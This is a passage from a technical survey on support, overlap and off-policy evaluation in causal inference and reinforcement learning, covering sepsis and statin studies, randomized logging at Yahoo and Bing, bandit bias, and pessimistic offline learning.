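Overlap weights and trimming can also work over a sequence of decisions, but the weight has to change as each person's history develops. *Longitudinal weighted and trimmed treatment effects with flip interventions* (2025) proposes an intervention that leaves people alone if they would take the target treatment anyway, and otherwise switches them to it with a probability equal to their weight. With trimming weights, for example, it switches only people whose propensity is above the cutoff.

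If nobody in the two-visit clinic continues treatment after a side effect, flipping towards "treat at both visits" leaves those patients untreated at the second visit. The result is the same as for the dynamic regime. A clinic could, in principle, carry out this intervention.

Comparing two flip interventions is harder. Suppose always treating and never treating would give every patient the same outcome, but stopping halfway would do harm. Flipping towards "always treat" would still look worse than flipping towards "never treat", because some patients would stop halfway.

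McClean and Díaz avoid this by weighting each person's difference in outcomes under two regimes:

$$E\Big[\{Y(\bar a)-Y(\bar a')\}\prod_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,w_t'\Big].$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar a'$ are the two treatment sequences. The weights $w_t$ and $w_t'$ depend on the person's chance of continuing with each sequence, given the covariates they would have under it. This effect is zero if the outcomes under the two sequences are always equal, and it doesn't require ordinary positivity. But nobody could carry out the intervention, because it depends on the same person's history under both sequences. Identification also requires a stronger form of exchangeability and some common support between the covariates that the two sequences produce. Without common support, the formula gives zero even if the true effect isn't zero.

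Hess and colleagues use a related idea to predict effects for individual patients. Their method gives more weight in training to histories after which both treatment sequences are likely. They prefer this to capping the propensities because an analyst can't measure the bias from a cap without knowing the missing potential outcomes.

### Using rewards and states in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains systems to make sequences of decisions. Some of its evaluation methods use rewards that arrive along the way. If $\rho_t$ is the importance weight for decision $t$ alone, the ordinary estimator multiplies all the rewards in a record by $\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_T$. Per-decision weighting instead uses

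$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_t)\,r_t.$$

Per-decision weighting multiplies each reward by only the weights for decisions up to that reward, because later actions can't change it. If each recorded action matches the deterministic policy being evaluated with probability 0.5, half of the records help estimate the first reward, but only about 1 in 1,000 help estimate the tenth. When the only reward comes at the end, as with survival, per-decision weighting is identical to ordinary weighting.

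Another approach uses the state, a summary of the patient's current condition. It assumes that the state contains everything in the history that helps predict later states and rewards, which researchers call the Markov property. Let $d_t^{\pi}(s)$ and $d_t^{0}(s)$ be the probabilities of state $s$ at decision $t$ under the target and logging policies. The policy's value is then

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}E_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{d_t^{\pi}(s_t)}{d_t^{0}(s_t)}\;\rho_t\,r_t\right].$$

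A ratio of state probabilities replaces the product of earlier weights. The corresponding support condition, called coverage, requires that the logging policy can reach every state-action pair that the target policy can reach. Results about precision usually also require a limit on how much more often the target policy reaches any pair than the logging policy does, which is similar to strict overlap.

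Coverage of the target policy's states avoids the exponential loss of overlap only when different histories lead to the same state. Suppose a logging policy treats with probability 0.5, the target policy always treats, and a patient's state depends only on the previous treatment. At the tenth decision, half of the logged patients are in the target policy's state, and half of those receive treatment, so about 2,500 of 10,000 records are useful. Now suppose instead that each treatment moves a patient up one step and a missed treatment sends them back to the start. Only one patient in 1,024 gets ten treatments in a row and reaches the tenth step, so the ratio of state probabilities there is 1,024. Coverage holds in both cases, but in the second only one history leads to the tenth step.

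Analysts must also estimate the ratio. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) tested DualDICE, which estimates it, on a sepsis simulator with 720 states, eight actions and five decisions. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1. DualDICE overestimated the policy's value by an average of 0.26. The 95% confidence interval was 0.263 to 0.265, so almost all of the error was bias. On a second simulator, its estimates were 0.76 too low.

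Fitted Q-evaluation avoids weights by working backwards from the last decision and using regression to predict the rewards still to come. It needs a correct outcome model, and it can extrapolate without any sign that it is doing so. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) used it in a study of 44,894 South Korean stroke patients because weighting left an effective sample size of only about 94 patients, or 0.21%. The study had just two decisions but six possible treatments, one of which accounted for 59% of patients and another for less than 2%.

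The method estimated that a learned policy would improve on doctors' decisions by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). After Rhee removed the part of the final reward predictable from patients' initial condition, the estimate fell to 0.0033 (p = 0.13). The method avoided the weights, but its estimate still depended on how ill the patients were initially.

### How many patients can evaluate a sepsis policy?

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage organs. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues used the records of 19,275 intensive care patients to show how difficult it is to evaluate a new way of treating sepsis (*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, 2018). Every four hours, a policy chose one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure, for a total of 25 possible actions. The only reward came at the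 end, +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

They summarized each patient's condition as one of 750 states. They learned a policy from 80% of the patients, evaluated it on the rest, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The learned policy always chose the same action in a given state, so a patient had a weight above zero only if every recorded action matched the policy's choice.

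| Policy | Patients with a weight above zero, of 3,855 | Their average stay, in four-hour intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 25 | 3.7 |
| Doctors' most common action in each state | 167 | 6 |
| All test patients | | 13 |

Gottesman and colleagues call these counts effective sample sizes, though the usual formula would give lower numbers if the weights were unequal. Even the deterministic policy closest to the doctors' practice matched only 4% of patients. Those patients were also unusual in that they tended to have short stays, which leave fewer chances for the policy and the doctors to disagree.

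Estimators without normalized weights gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. A model of how patients' states change gave a value of about 70 for the learned policy and about 30 for the doctors. Gottesman and colleagues calculate that a value of 50 would mean that no patient died. A doubly robust estimator with normalized weights also gave the learned policy a higher value than the doctors, but some of the model's overestimate carried over into this result.

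A per-decision estimator with normalized weights, which did not use such a model, ranked "never treat" highest instead. The only patients who matched that policy throughout were those whose doctors gave them neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with.

Other researchers had compared mortality with the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given. Mortality was lowest when the two doses matched, which seemed to support the learned policy. But Gottesman and colleagues found much the same pattern when the recommendation was a random dose or no treatment, largely because sicker patients received higher doses.

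They recommend evaluating policies that stay close to what doctors do and allow more than one action in each state, so that more patients have a weight above zero. Using fewer states would also make matches easier to find, but it could hide differences between patients that influenced treatment. The learned policy also depends heavily on how the states are defined. When they grouped patients into 100 states from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original one on only 26% of treatment choices.

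A more recent sepsis study had the same problem. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) tested a policy based on a language model on 500 patients. The effective sample size was 1.9, even after capping 47% of the per-decision weights, and one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight.

### Where a cohort of millions lost its sample

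A large cohort can also provide very little information. As a check on its main analysis, *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* estimated the effect of taking cholesterol-lowering statins continuously for up to ten years. The check included about 9.5 million British patients who were not taking statins at the start and 354,000 who were. It stopped counting people when they changed treatment, and used three sets of weights to adjust for initial treatment, keeping to the regime and leaving the study.

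The table gives the effective sample size, as a share of the group, for two of these sets separately and for all three combined. The figures come from the simpler of the study's two weighting models.

| Years | Untreated: initial treatment | Untreated: keeping to the regime | Untreated: all weights | Treated: initial treatment | Treated: keeping to the regime | Treated: all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
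| 1 | 87% | 99.9% | 7.3 million | 0.7% | 99% | 1,360 |
| 3 | 87% | 1.3% | 1,828 | 0.7% | 97% | 538 |
| 5 | 87% | 0.1% | 121 | 0.7% | 95% | 354 |
| 10 | 87% | below 0.1% | 1 | 0.7% | 87% | 18 |

Among treated people, most of the information loss came from the initial treatment, since few of them resembled the typical untreated person. Among untreated people, most of it came from the requirement to stay untreated. Those at high risk of heart disease were likely to start treatment, so the few who did not had to represent those who did.

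At ten years, dividing by the sum of the weights gave an estimate that statins multiply the risk of heart disease and stroke by 28.5, while dividing by the number of people gave 0.78. The researchers then excluded people with less than a 1% chance of remaining in the study, keeping to their regime, or receiving either of the two initial treatments. This raised the ten-year effective sample size to about 72,000, or 2.4% of those remaining, and changed the two estimates to 1.28 and 1.05.

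Even with better overlap, the results disagreed with randomized trials, which show that statins reduce the risk. Even at one year, when the restricted cohort kept more than half of its effective sample size, the estimates were 1.7 and 1.5. The researchers suspect that exchangeability also failed. Many people had started statins long before the study began, so their recorded cholesterol and blood pressure may already have reflected the treatment.

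## How does randomized logging secure support?

In the statin study, doctors and patients decided who took the drug. A designer who controls how a system chooses actions can secure both exchangeability and positivity, as in a randomized experiment. The system calculates a probability for each action from the recorded context, uses a random number generator to pick an action according to those probabilities, and stores the context, the action and its probability.

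The random number has no connection with the outcome. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* points out that this rules out confounding by both known and unknown causes. Positivity holds if every action of interest has a probability above zero. Both guarantees cover only the actions and contexts in the design. If a clinic randomizes treatment in group A but never treats group B, it still has no data on treated patients in group B.

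### What a probability floor buys

Epsilon-greedy logging is a common way to guarantee support. With probability $1-\epsilon$, the system takes the action that currently looks best. Otherwise it picks uniformly at random from all $K$ actions, so every action has probability at least $\epsilon/K$.

With 10,000 actions and $\epsilon=0.05$, this floor is 0.000005. If the target policy always takes an action that the system does not rank first, the few records of that action each have a weight of 200,000.

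An estimate can be imprecise even when support is guaranteed. Suppose there is one context and the action earns a click 10% of the time. A log of one million records contains the action five times on average, and the IPS estimate has a standard error of 0.14, which is larger than the true value of 0.10. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 200 million records, or 200,000 records if there were ten actions instead of 10,000.

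### Random logs at Yahoo and Bing

*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) uses logs from Yahoo's front page. For ten days in November 2009, Yahoo showed some visitors an article picked uniformly at random from a pool of about 20, which produced about 40 million records. Uniform selection makes the minimum probability of showing any article as high as possible, in this case about 1 in 20.

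To test a new algorithm, the researchers went through the log in order. If the algorithm chose the article that the visitor had seen, they kept the record and let the algorithm learn from it; otherwise they skipped it. Each record had a 1 in 20 chance of matching, whatever the algorithm preferred, so the matching records had the same distribution as records from a live run. The method therefore works even for algorithms that change as they learn, but it discards about 95% of the log. The estimated click rates were close to those of a policy that Yahoo ran live on the same days.

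Li, Chu and colleagues acknowledge that uniform randomization can do too much harm when bad choices have serious consequences. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* describes a less risky design at the search engine Bing, where engineers randomized the threshold that an advertisement must reach to appear prominently on the page. They multiplied the usual threshold by a random number that averaged 1 and was between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases.

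After collecting 22 million result pages, the engineers reweighted them to predict the effect of lowering thresholds by about 18%. The predictions closely matched the results of a separate live test. The randomization slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. The engineers could also use the same log to estimate the effects of other changes, such as making the threshold depend on the search query. But the estimates quickly became very uncertain outside the range of thresholds they had tried.

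### Recording the probabilities

Randomization only helps if the logged probabilities are correct. Suppose a system logs a 5% probability of showing an article, but an editor has pinned the article to the page for an hour. The true probability during that hour is 100%, so when evaluating a policy that always shows the article, these records should get a weight of 1, but the logged probability gives them a weight of 20.

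Yahoo had a similar problem. Business rules sometimes forced its live algorithms to show a particular article, and the logs did not record when this happened. The rules seemed to change every algorithm's click rate by about the same factor, so the researchers could still compare algorithms.

When the data is recorded also matters. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) describes a service that records each decision as the system makes it and adds the reward later. If a shop instead looked up the customer's profile when the reward arrived, the profile might already include the purchase, in which case the recorded context would contain the outcome.

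### Choosing the logging probabilities

Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, ask which logging probabilities make the IPS estimator most accurate. For a single context, rewards of 0 or 1 and full support, its variance is

$$\frac1n\Big[\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2\,\mu(a)}{\pi_0(a)}-V(\pi)^2\Big].$$

An action adds most to the variance when the target policy often takes it, it often earns a reward, and the log rarely contains it. Rewards matter because a large weight has no effect when it multiplies a reward of zero. The designer therefore wants to log both the actions the target policy takes and those that earn rewards. These may be different actions, which is why Douglas and colleagues describe a "reward–coverage tradeoff".

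If the designer knows the target policy and the mean rewards, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the best probabilities:

$$\Big(\sum_a\pi(a)\sqrt{\mu(a)}\Big)^2\le\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2\mu(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\;\sum_a\pi_0(a).$$

The last sum is 1, so the left side is the smallest possible value of the first term in the variance. The two sides are equal when $\pi_0(a)$ is proportional to $\pi(a)\sqrt{\mu(a)}$.

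In an example from the paper, action 1 earns a reward 90% of the time and action 2 10% of the time. The table adds the variance per record for three ways of logging.

| Target's probability of action 1 | Best logging probability of action 1 | Variance, uniform logging | Variance, running the target policy | Variance, best logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.788 | 0.148 | 0.112 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.112 |

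In the first row, uniform logging needs about seven times as many records as the best design. In both rows, the best design gives a more precise estimate than running the target policy. It also earns more while collecting the data (0.30 per record in the second row, compared with 0.18).

The preference for high rewards depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If the log recorded a click as 0 and no click as −1, the same calculation would favour actions that rarely get clicks. The formula gives the best design for IPS on one particular reward scale, and an estimator that uses an outcome model would need a different design.

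A designer who knows less can only limit the worst case. If the rewards are unknown, the best choice is to log data with the target policy. If the target policy is also unknown, uniform logging is the best of the designs that give every action some probability. The worst target policy for any log always takes the rarest action, and uniform logging makes the rarest action as common as possible.

This guarantee is weak because the worst-case variance is $(K-1)/n$, which is 9 for ten actions and a single record. Douglas and colleagues point out that always logging the same action would have a worst-case squared error of only 1, although the log would contain no information about the other nine actions.

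The epsilon-greedy example with one million records has the same problem. The IPS estimate has a mean squared error of about 0.02. If the system had never tried the action, IPS would estimate its value as zero, with a squared error of only 0.01. But IPS would also estimate zero for an excellent action, so a smaller error does not always mean a more useful log.

### What a personalized log leaves out

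Douglas and colleagues use a simulation with 10,000 possible actions to illustrate how a well-designed logging policy can reduce the data needed. The target policy chooses with equal probability among the ten actions with the highest rewards, and a personalized logging policy does the same using estimated rewards. They report that 1,000 personalized records gave about the same accuracy as 100,000 uniform ones.

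Uniform logging is inefficient here because it rarely selects any of the target policy's ten actions. A log of 100,000 uniform records contains only about 100 that involve one of these actions, and a log of 1,000 contains about one.

But the personalized log has no data on 9,990 actions, which can include some that the target policy takes. At the simulation's noise level, the estimated top ten would on average contain fewer than half of the true top ten. IPS counts the rewards of the missing actions as zero, and collecting more records with the personalized policy would not correct this. The log would also be useless for evaluating a policy that recommends other actions.

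Full support can be more efficient than this. In another simulation, where the target policy chose among 200 actions, logging only the top-ranked actions gave about one-fiftieth of the mean squared error of softmax logging, which supports every action. But making the probabilities proportional to a power of the estimated rewards also supported every action, and its error was nearly as low as that of logging only the top ones. Each of the three methods used its best setting for that simulation, which a designer would have to guess in advance.

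### Randomness that nobody planned

Companies often have logs from systems that never randomized but may have changed over time. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) treats such changes as a source of randomness. If a site always shows advertisement A on Monday and B on Tuesday, and similar visitors come in equal numbers on both days, the combined log resembles one from a policy that chose between the two advertisements with a coin toss.

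One method estimates how often each advertisement appeared in each context and uses that frequency as the propensity. It raises any propensity below a chosen floor to the floor, which makes the estimator undervalue rarely shown advertisements.

The method assumes that visitors and their responses have the same distribution throughout. Suppose A and B both get clicks from 10% of visitors on a normal day, but B runs on Tuesday, a holiday when people click twice as often. B would then appear twice as good as A. Adjusting for the day would remove the confounding, but positivity would fail because each day had only one advertisement. Randomizing the advertisements within each day would avoid this problem.

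Cutoffs offer another source of natural variation. Suppose a shop sends coupons to customers whose predicted response is above 0.6. Customers at 0.59 and 0.61 are nearly alike, but only the second gets a coupon. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) defines an approximate propensity score as the average probability of an action in a neighbourhood of a context, as the neighbourhood shrinks towards zero. At a smooth cutoff this score is one-half, even though the policy is deterministic.

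If mean outcomes change continuously, the data identify the effect of a coupon on customers at the cutoff. To evaluate policies that treat customers further from it, Narita and colleagues assume that the effect is the same for everyone. This would be badly wrong in the clinic, where treatment helps group A and harms group B. When the effect does vary, the method still estimates the effect at the cutoff, which is useful for deciding whether to move the cutoff slightly.

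An application of the method to Mercari, an online marketplace, estimated that sending coupons to more customers would bring in more revenue than the coupons cost. This conclusion is more reliable for customers who just missed a coupon than for those far below the cutoff.

### When past results influence what the log contains

Bandit algorithms try an action more often after it does well, which can bias even a simple average of its rewards. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and an algorithm tries it a second time only if the first reward is 1. The average is 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. Its expected value is therefore 0.375, although the action's true mean reward is 0.5.

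*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that many standard bandit algorithms produce this kind of bias. Later tries bring an action's average back down after a lucky start, but after an unlucky start the algorithm tends to stop trying the action, so the low average remains.

An analyst can correct the bias if the algorithm keeps every action's probability at or above a minimum and records the probabilities. Suppose the algorithm still makes a second try 10% of the time after a failure. The plain average then has an expected value of 0.39. If the analyst gives each of these second tries a weight of 10 and divides the weighted total by the two rounds, the expected value is exactly 0.5.

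*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that the bias can be upward when the results also determine when to stop or which action to report. If two such actions are tried once each and the analyst reports the better result, the expected value of the reported result is 0.75.

Correct weights remove the bias, but confidence intervals are harder to construct because the records are not independent. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy* (Kato and Kaneko, 2020) considers algorithms that keep their action probabilities fixed within each batch of records and update them between batches. The method calculates an estimate for each batch and combines the results. An extension requires each action to have support in at least one batch, not in all of them, so the system could offer actions 1, 2 and 3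 in the first batch and 1, 2 and 4 in the second. The contexts and rewards must have the same distribution in every batch.

One test of the method used data from CyberAgent, a Japanese advertising company that ran a bandit algorithm alongside uniform random selection. The test estimated the average reward of random selection from the bandit's log, then compared the estimate with the observed average. Giving more weight to the more precise batches reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to less than 0.0001.

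The confidence intervals were less reliable. In tests on six other data sets with 1,500 records each, the precision-weighted method's 95% intervals contained the true value between 0% and 92% of the time, depending on the data set and logging policy. With equal weights, the range was 85% to 100%.

### Actions too harmful to randomize

In the thin clinic, 100 of the 10,000 patients are in group B and receive treatment, which lowers each patient's outcome by 4 points. If outcomes vary around the group's mean with variance 1, the first ten of these patients would give a standard error of 0.32, small enough to detect the harm. With a fixed floor, a study like this would keep harming patients after detecting the harm, so it needs a rule for stopping early.

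If there is already good reason to expect serious harm, even ten patients may be too many. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* gives a milder example from advertising, where engineers consider some policies not worth trying because those policies are known to encourage fraud. Leaving out such actions is reasonable, but the log then can't show whether the designer was right about them.

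Other designs, which Douglas and colleagues review, require the logging policy to achieve at least a set share of the current policy's reward. This limits the average loss, but the logging policy could still include an action that is disastrous for a few people if it chose that action rarely enough. Designers can avoid this by first excluding unacceptable actions for each kind of person and randomizing only among the rest.

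### Actions that are new

A probability floor cannot produce data on an action that did not exist when the system made the log. Yahoo's editors refreshed their pool of articles every hour, so an article had support only while it was in the pool. Learning about a new action without relying on data from similar ones requires trying it.

Tran-The and colleagues reduce new experimentation by using the old log for actions it covers well. Their algorithm calculates a range of plausible rewards for each remaining action and tries the one with the highest upper limit, unless a well-covered action looks even better. In their bound on the total reward lost, the part due to exploration grows with the square root of the number of actions left to explore. If the log covers 950 of 1,000 actions well, this part is about 22% of what it would be with no log, for the same number of tries. Errors in the reward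 estimates from the log add further loss each time the algorithm relies on those estimates.

This approach favours actions whose rewards are uncertain but might be high. In the empty clinic, treating group B could produce an outcome as high as 5, while the outcome without treatment is known to be 0. The algorithm would therefore treat patients in group B until the results showed that treatment was harming them.

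## How does a learned agent estimate actions it never takes?

An agent that learns while it acts is both the logging policy and the analyst. It chooses actions using estimates from data that its own earlier choices produced. If it never takes an action, or stops taking it, it gets no new data of its own to correct its estimate of that action. The table shows where such an estimate can come from, using invented figures for a clinic that no longer treats group B.

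| Source of the estimate | Example for treating group B | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Past exploration | Two patients treated years ago averaged −1 | Those two patients were typical |
| Other agents' data | Treated patients at another hospital averaged −3 | The hospitals' patients are alike |
| Generalization | Treatment gave +2 in group A, so predict +2 | The groups respond alike |
| A prior or default value | The software starts every estimate at 0 | Whoever chose the starting value |

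Default values can matter a great deal in Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method. It estimates a Q-value for each action in each state, which is the expected total reward from taking that action and then choosing the best actions. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) prove in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that Q-learning from a fixed data set finds the correct values for an altered environment. In that environment, any action missing from the data ends the process and gives a reward equal to its starting Q-value.

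If every Q-value starts at 0, a missing action's rank among the others depends on the zero point of the reward scale, as with IPS. Programmers often use random starting values instead, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the agent may then choose an unseen action only because its random value was high.

### How a greedy agent gets stuck

A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest estimated reward. Suppose it has two actions, or "arms", that each give a reward of 1 (a success) or 0. The better arm succeeds 70% of the time and the other 50%, and the agent starts by trying each once. There is a 15% chance ($0.3\times0.5$) that the better arm fails and the other succeeds. The agent then never tries the better arm again, because the other arm's average includes a success and so stays above 0. After 10,000 rounds, it has an accurate estimate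 of the worse arm but still estimates the better arm's reward as 0, based on one trial.

An overestimate would correct itself, as with the bandit algorithms described earlier, because the agent would keep trying the arm.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) uses an example of this kind to introduce a general theorem about when greedy agents fail. It defines a "decoy" as an alternative set of mean rewards whose best arm has the same mean as it does in reality, where another arm is better. An agent that settles on the decoy's best arm sees what it would see if the decoy were true. This is the two-worlds argument again, but here the data are missing because of the agent's own choices.

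Slivkins and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of possible reward functions, a greedy agent's average loss per round is certain to shrink towards zero only if no decoy exists. If one does exist, an agent that has tried each arm once has a positive (though possibly tiny) chance of staying on the wrong arm forever.

Generalization can rule out decoys. If the agent knows that the two arms' means add up to 1.2 and learns that one is 0.5, it can infer that the other is 0.7. But weaker assumptions often aren't enough, and greedy agents fail in almost all problems where they know only that rewards are linear in an arm's features, or that similar arms have similar rewards. When rewards are linear in the context, sufficiently varied contexts can prevent this failure.

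### When not exploring is optimal

Planning ahead does not always solve the problem. In 1974, the economist Michael Rothschild showed that a seller who does not know how demand depends on price may never learn it, even by following the optimal policy, as Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) explain in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006) compares the seller's problem to a two-armed bandit and attributes the failure to learn to the opportunity cost of experimenting.

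A simple case shows how this works. One arm always pays 0.5. The other, which the agent has never tried, pays either 0.6 every time or 0 every time, so a single try would settle the matter. Suppose each round's reward counts 90% as much as the previous round's. If $p$ is the agent's probability that the untried arm is better, trying it is worthwhile when

$$0.6\,p+0.9\times0.5\,(1-p)>0.5,$$

which means $p>1/3$. (Both sides are average rewards per round, weighted by when they arrive.) An agent that starts with a probability of 30% will never try the arm, and will still have a probability of 30% after a million rounds. If later rewards count 99% as much, the threshold falls to about 5%.

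Even an agent that varies its actions can end up at one that teaches it nothing. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, the probability of a sale at price $p$ is either $1.4-0.9p$ or $0.8-0.3p$. Both formulas give 50% at a price of 1. A seller who gives the second formula a probability of two-thirds expects average revenue of $p(1-0.5p)$, which is highest at a price of 1. A sale at that price is equally likely under both formulas, so the seller's belief never changes. The best price is about 0.78 or 1.33, depending on which formula is right. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller who maximizes expected revenue from the next customer can get stuck at an uninformative price. They also show that modified policies that avoid such prices keep the total expected loss below a fixed limit.

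### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Game theorists call a stable situation of this kind a self-confirming equilibrium (Levine and Fudenberg, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, 1993). Each player responds optimally to beliefs about the other players, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play but can be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. No player ever observes anything that contradicts these beliefs, however often the game repeats.

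For a single agent, the environment takes the place of the other players. Suppose the clinic's doctors believe that treatment would lower outcomes in group B by 4, so they never treat that group. They are right in world 1 but wrong in world 2, where treatment would raise outcomes by 4. Their records and behaviour are the same in both worlds.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium and the Lucas Critique* contrasts mistaken beliefs that keep a government from acting with those that lead it to adopt a new policy. The results of a new policy provide evidence against the mistaken belief behind it, but a government that doesn't act gets no such evidence, so its mistake can last indefinitely.

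### Extrapolation error

Overestimates can also persist in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed data set and cannot try the actions it overestimates. Fujimoto and colleagues use the term "extrapolation error" for unrealistic value estimates of state-action pairs missing from the data.

Choosing the highest estimate makes the problem worse. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, but the highest of the ten estimates averages 1.54. Q-learning uses the highest estimate to update the value of the previous state, so an error in the estimate for an untried action can spread to actions that are well represented in the data.

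Fujimoto and colleagues tested this with a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. They trained an agent with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, on three kinds of data:

| Data | How the researchers collected them |
|---|---|
| Final buffer | All one million steps from another agent's training, with a lot of random noise in its actions |
| Concurrent | The experience of another agent during its training, with both agents learning from the same records |
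| Imitation | One million steps from a fully trained agent |

In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data. In the concurrent experiment, the gap was large in every trial, although both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. With the expert's data, the offline agent soon began choosing actions that the expert never took, because it had overestimated their value. An agent that could act would have tried those actions and discovered the mistake.

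Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, trains a second model to suggest actions similar to those in the data. The agent slightly adjusts these suggestions and chooses the one with the highest estimated value. In every task, it matched or beat the agent that collected the data. In one task, the data came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time, and the new agent did much better than that expert. Simple imitation did best when the data came from an expert that didn't act at random.

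### Learning from another agent's data

The concurrent experiment in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) adapts a 1963 study of vision to artificial agents. In that study, Held and Hein linked two kittens so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movement. Only that kitten developed normal vision. In the 2021 version, an "active" agent played Atari games, and a "passive" agent with the same type of neural network learned from the same records in the same order. The networks differed only in their random starting values.

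The passive agent generally failed to learn to play well. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states that the active agent visited, on average across 57 games. They tended to agree about the value of the action that the active agent preferred, but agreed less about the values of the other actions. The active agent rarely took those other actions, so the records contained little evidence about their values.

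In a second experiment, the passive agent began as a copy of a trained agent. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy continued to learn from the original's games. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. Training therefore damaged estimates that had been good enough to play well. A neural network uses the same parameters for many actions, so an update based on one action can change the estimates for others. If the data rarely include those actions, nothing corrects the change.

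Ostrovski and colleagues also tested whether using estimated future values in training caused the performance gap. Giving the passive agent the active agent's estimates removed the overestimation but closed only a small part of the gap. Adding more random actions to the data helped. The gap also shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%. These results are for one family of algorithms and a memory of one million recent steps. Other researchers had trained agents successfully on a fixed set of 200 million steps, which covers many more actions.

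### Pessimism and its cost

Many offline algorithms now subtract a penalty from the value of any action that the data cover poorly. The agent chooses the action with the highest lower bound, $\hat R(a)-\Gamma(a)$, where $\hat R(a)$ is the estimated reward of action $a$ and $\Gamma(a)$ is its margin of error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) illustrates the idea with three arms. The figures here are invented.

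| Arm | Estimate | Margin of error | Lower bound | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

A greedy agent chooses arm 2 and loses 0.40 compared with the best arm. A pessimistic agent chooses arm 3 and loses 0.10. The general guarantee takes one line. Let $\hat a$ be the pessimistic choice and $a^*$ the best action. If every margin of error holds, then

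$$R(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat R(\hat a)-\Gamma(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat R(a^*)-\Gamma(a^*)\ \ge\ R(a^*)-2\,\Gamma(a^*).$$

The loss is at most twice the margin of error for the best action, even if the data cover the other actions poorly. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the method to sequences of decisions by subtracting the penalty at every step of the value calculation.

The guarantee is useless if the best action is missing from the data, because its margin of error is then the whole range of possible rewards. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered actions even if their true value is high. In the clinic, a pessimistic agent makes the same choice as the maximin rule and never treats group B, in world 1 or world 2. It values that treatment at −5, the lowest possible outcome, but this value comes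 from the decision rule and contains no information about how patients would respond.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) measured how penalizing disagreement between models limits exploration. Their data covered only one of two arms, which gave a reward half the time. They trained a set of reward models that agreed closely about this arm and disagreed widely about the other. With a large enough penalty for disagreement, the agent always chose the first arm. Without the penalty, the agent treated each model as a possible description of the environment and learned to try the second arm briefly before settling on the better one.

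The second approach did slightly worse when the unseen arm was bad and much better when it was good. For example, over 100 rounds, trying an arm that gives a reward 10% of the time ten times would lose 4 rewards on average, while finding an arm that gives one 90% of the time would gain 40. This works only if the agent can still learn after training and can tolerate the possible losses from trying the arm. In tests on 33 data sets, the unpenalized method was about as good overall as the leading pessimistic ones, and it beat the best previous results on seven. It did best where the original data came from poor policies.

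A large pessimistic penalty can do less harm than a small one if it is applied evenly. Subtracting 5 from the value of every action leaves their order unchanged, but subtracting 1 from only the best action can make the agent choose another. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, prove a related result for problems with symmetries, such as a robot arm that faces the same task from different angles. They show that a strong penalty that treats equivalent situations alike can lead to better generalization than a mild one that doesn't. Uneven data tend to produce uneven penalties, so they suggest training the policy to act consistently across equivalent situations.

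### Rare responses in language models

After learning to predict text, a language model often goes through reinforcement learning. It writes responses to prompts, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. The model produces its own training data, and the base model (the version before this stage) determines which responses it is likely to try first.

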